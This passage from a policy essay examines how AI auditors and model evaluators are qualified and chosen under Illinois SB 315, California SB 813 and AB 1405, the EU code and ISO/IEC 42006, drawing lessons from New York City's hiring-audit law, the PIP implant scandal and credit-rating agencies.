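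| Illinois SB 315 | "Demonstrated competence" | Experience of hiring experts in frontier-model safety | Not required | No financial interest in either direction | Developer | No procedure |
| California SB 813 | Enough technical expertise on staff | Left to the agency | Not required | No operational or management dependence | State agency | Suspension or termination |
| California AB 1405 | No test in the digest | No rule in the digest | No rule in the digest | No interest likely to impair judgement | State agency keeps the registry | Removal from the registry |
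| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors competent in AI | AI management systems | No published error rate | No certifying of one's own advice | Accreditation body | Loss of accreditation |

All six have some rule on independence, but none requires evaluators or auditors to publish an error rate. That may be because independence is easier to write into law. A legislator can forbid shareholdings in one sentence, while a proficiency test needs people to write it, mark it and keep it secret.

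### Auditing compliance and testing a model

The Illinois law and California's registry cover compliance audits, in which the auditor checks whether a company followed rules. Both California laws define a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The external evaluators in the EU code instead test the model.

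Suppose a developer commits in its published framework to ask each new model 200 questions about working with viruses and to hold back any model that scores above 60%. An auditor finds that the staff asked the questions, the model scored 55%, and the right manager approved the release, so the developer has complied. But suppose 15% of the reference answers were wrong, and the model lost marks on all of those questions. It then answered about 65% of the remaining questions correctly (0.55/0.85), which is over the limit. A virologist might have noticed the wrong answers, but an auditor who checked only whether the developer had followed its procedure would have had no reason to look for them.

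The same gap between checking a company's procedures and checking its product has already harmed patients. The French company PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women and secretly filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. A German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system and visited regularly, but it examined procedures and documents, not the implants themselves. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. The EU's highest court held in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to test products or make unannounced visits, but had to act on signs that something was wrong.

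Compliance audits are still worth having. A developer that promises to test its models and then skips the tests is a serious danger, and an experienced auditor is probably better than a virologist at noticing a missing document. Auditing and expert evaluation can also support each other. The Illinois framework must explain how a developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, so an auditor can check whether the developer followed the framework and record who the third parties were.

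SB 813 does not clearly separate auditing from model testing. It defines a verification organisation as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts compliance audits for others, but it does not require a verification organisation to conduct compliance audits in order to register. The state agency will have to decide whether it is designating auditors, model testers or both, and it would do best to list them separately.

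### New York City's hiring audits

New York City has more experience with compulsory AI audits than most places. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has applied to employers who use certain software to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. They must get a bias audit from an independent auditor no more than a year before using the software, and publish a summary of the audit. The city does not require auditors to have any particular qualifications, but it does not count them as independent if they helped to develop, use or distribute the software, or if they work for or have a financial interest in the employer or the seller.

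Almost anyone with a spreadsheet can do the main calculation. If the software selects 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 45%/60%, or 0.75. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of them. Judging whether the data are complete and suitable is harder, and the city does not test auditors on that. The law also doesn't require an employer to stop using the software if a ratio is poor.

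In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to candidates. The other employers may still have been following the law, which covers only software that replaces human judgement or carries great weight in the decision. An employer can decide for itself that its software does neither, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

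For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who worked under the law. The interviewees disagreed widely about who was a legitimate auditor, and auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software sellers. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

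These studies show that rules about who may audit achieve little when the client can decide that it doesn't need an audit. Most employers apparently published none, so the studies can't show whether better-qualified auditors would have protected more candidates. The Illinois law is harder to avoid, because revenue and computing power are easier to check than how much weight a manager gives to a program's advice. New York's experience is also a reason not to rely on complaints, since candidates seldom know that software rejected them, just as the public seldom knows how a developer tested its model.

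### Proposals to change who chooses

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a clearinghouse for AI evaluations. Having such a body assign evaluators would address a weakness of both the EU code and the Illinois law, which let developers choose their own. Assigning auditors this way was one of the changes that made pollution audits in Gujarat more honest.

A clearinghouse would still have to know which evaluators understand viruses and which understand computer networks. In a small field, the clearinghouse would become powerful, and developers would have a strong reason to influence its membership list. It should therefore publish its criteria and assignments, and let rejected evaluators appeal.

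The digital rights group CDT has instead suggested factors to consider in designing outside assessments. Factors are more flexible than fixed requirements and suit a field where good practice is still changing. The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Daubert*, but few of the state judges surveyed clearly understood its technical factors. People applying such factors to AI would need training or expert staff.

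Neither approach measures performance, but regulators could measure it at modest cost. They could assemble the records of a fictional developer, plant 20 breaches of the rules, and ask applicants to find them. An auditor who found 18 would have a detection rate of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. That interval is too wide to rank good firms, but the test would expose a firm that found only six. The records should also contain entries that look odd but break no rules, so that an auditor can't do well by objecting to everything. California's agency could add such a test to its criteria before 2028, because SB 813 sets only a minimum. The AI Office could award points for one.

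### Objections to approval in advance

The most immediate objection is that too few people would qualify. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts that few auditors will meet the state's requirements at first. Financial auditors may not know enough about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the necessary independence. The law firm suggests that companies experienced in related work, such as cybersecurity audits, could learn the skills they lack by 2028.

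Each added requirement shrinks the pool of qualified evaluators. As a hypothetical example, if 20 organisations could evaluate advanced models, but only half had no significant ties to the developer and only a quarter of those knew enough biology, two or three would remain. A developer could therefore easily end up relying on the EU's exemption. Joint teams, such as an accounting firm working with a safety research group, would help.

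In Illinois, a representative of TechNet, a technology industry group, raised a related objection, telling the committee that private auditors would have to make very subjective decisions without national standards or certifications. Her concern was reasonable, since "generally accepted auditing standards" developed mainly for financial accounts. But no one can learn which standards work until someone does the first audits, and the Illinois law gives auditors until 2028 to prepare.

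Requiring approval could also exclude the outsiders who find the most embarrassing mistakes. Nobody had appointed FutureHouse, for example, to check the answers in Humanity's Last Exam. A graduate student who tests a public chatbot may be unable to pay a registration fee. California's definition avoids much of this problem because it wouldn't cover the student, who isn't auditing a company's compliance for a client. A developer might still use a register as an excuse to refuse access to anyone not on it. Lawmakers could prevent this by limiting registration to people who sign legally required audits, and by stating that anyone may test a model and publish the results.

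Requiring evaluators to renew their registration partly addresses the worry that credentials go out of date quickly, but a new CV alone doesn't show that their knowledge is current. The Dutch register can require recent reports, and an AI register could require recent evaluations of current models. That requirement would favour organisations that developers already give access to, since others can't easily get experience with unreleased models. Regulators could give newcomers a conditional registration, as the Dutch do, and have them work alongside an established team.

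Certifiers may also come to serve the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies were paid by the issuers of mortgage securities and gave high ratings to many securities that later failed. The agencies had official recognition and experienced staff, but an issuer who disliked a rating could try another agency. Any system in which AI developers choose among approved certifiers carries the same risk. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, but often collect their fees from them. They can reduce the risk by re-examining a random sample of finished audits and publishing each firm's results.

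The Business Software Alliance, an industry group that opposed both California laws, feared that the state would create its own auditing rules while national and international standards were still developing. Different rules in every state would waste the time of the few auditors there are. SB 813 tells the agency to follow existing standards where practicable and to accept reports written to meet similar requirements elsewhere, which should limit the waste if other states do the same.

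Some AI companies have supported regulation. OpenAI supported both California laws, and both OpenAI and Anthropic testified for the Illinois bill. Anthropic, which will have to hire an auditor under the Illinois law, was also among those whose requests shaped its amendments. It makes sense to consult developers because they know what an audit would involve, but they also know which wording would be easiest to satisfy.

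Audit firms also have a financial interest. Schellman, whose chief executive warned about narrow assessments, sells assessments. A law that requires audits creates demand for such firms, and strict entry requirements protect existing firms from new competitors. Their warnings may well be right, and they know from experience how clients try to limit an audit. But a regulator who consults only developers and audit firms will miss the views of the hospitals, officials and members of the public who must rely on the reports.
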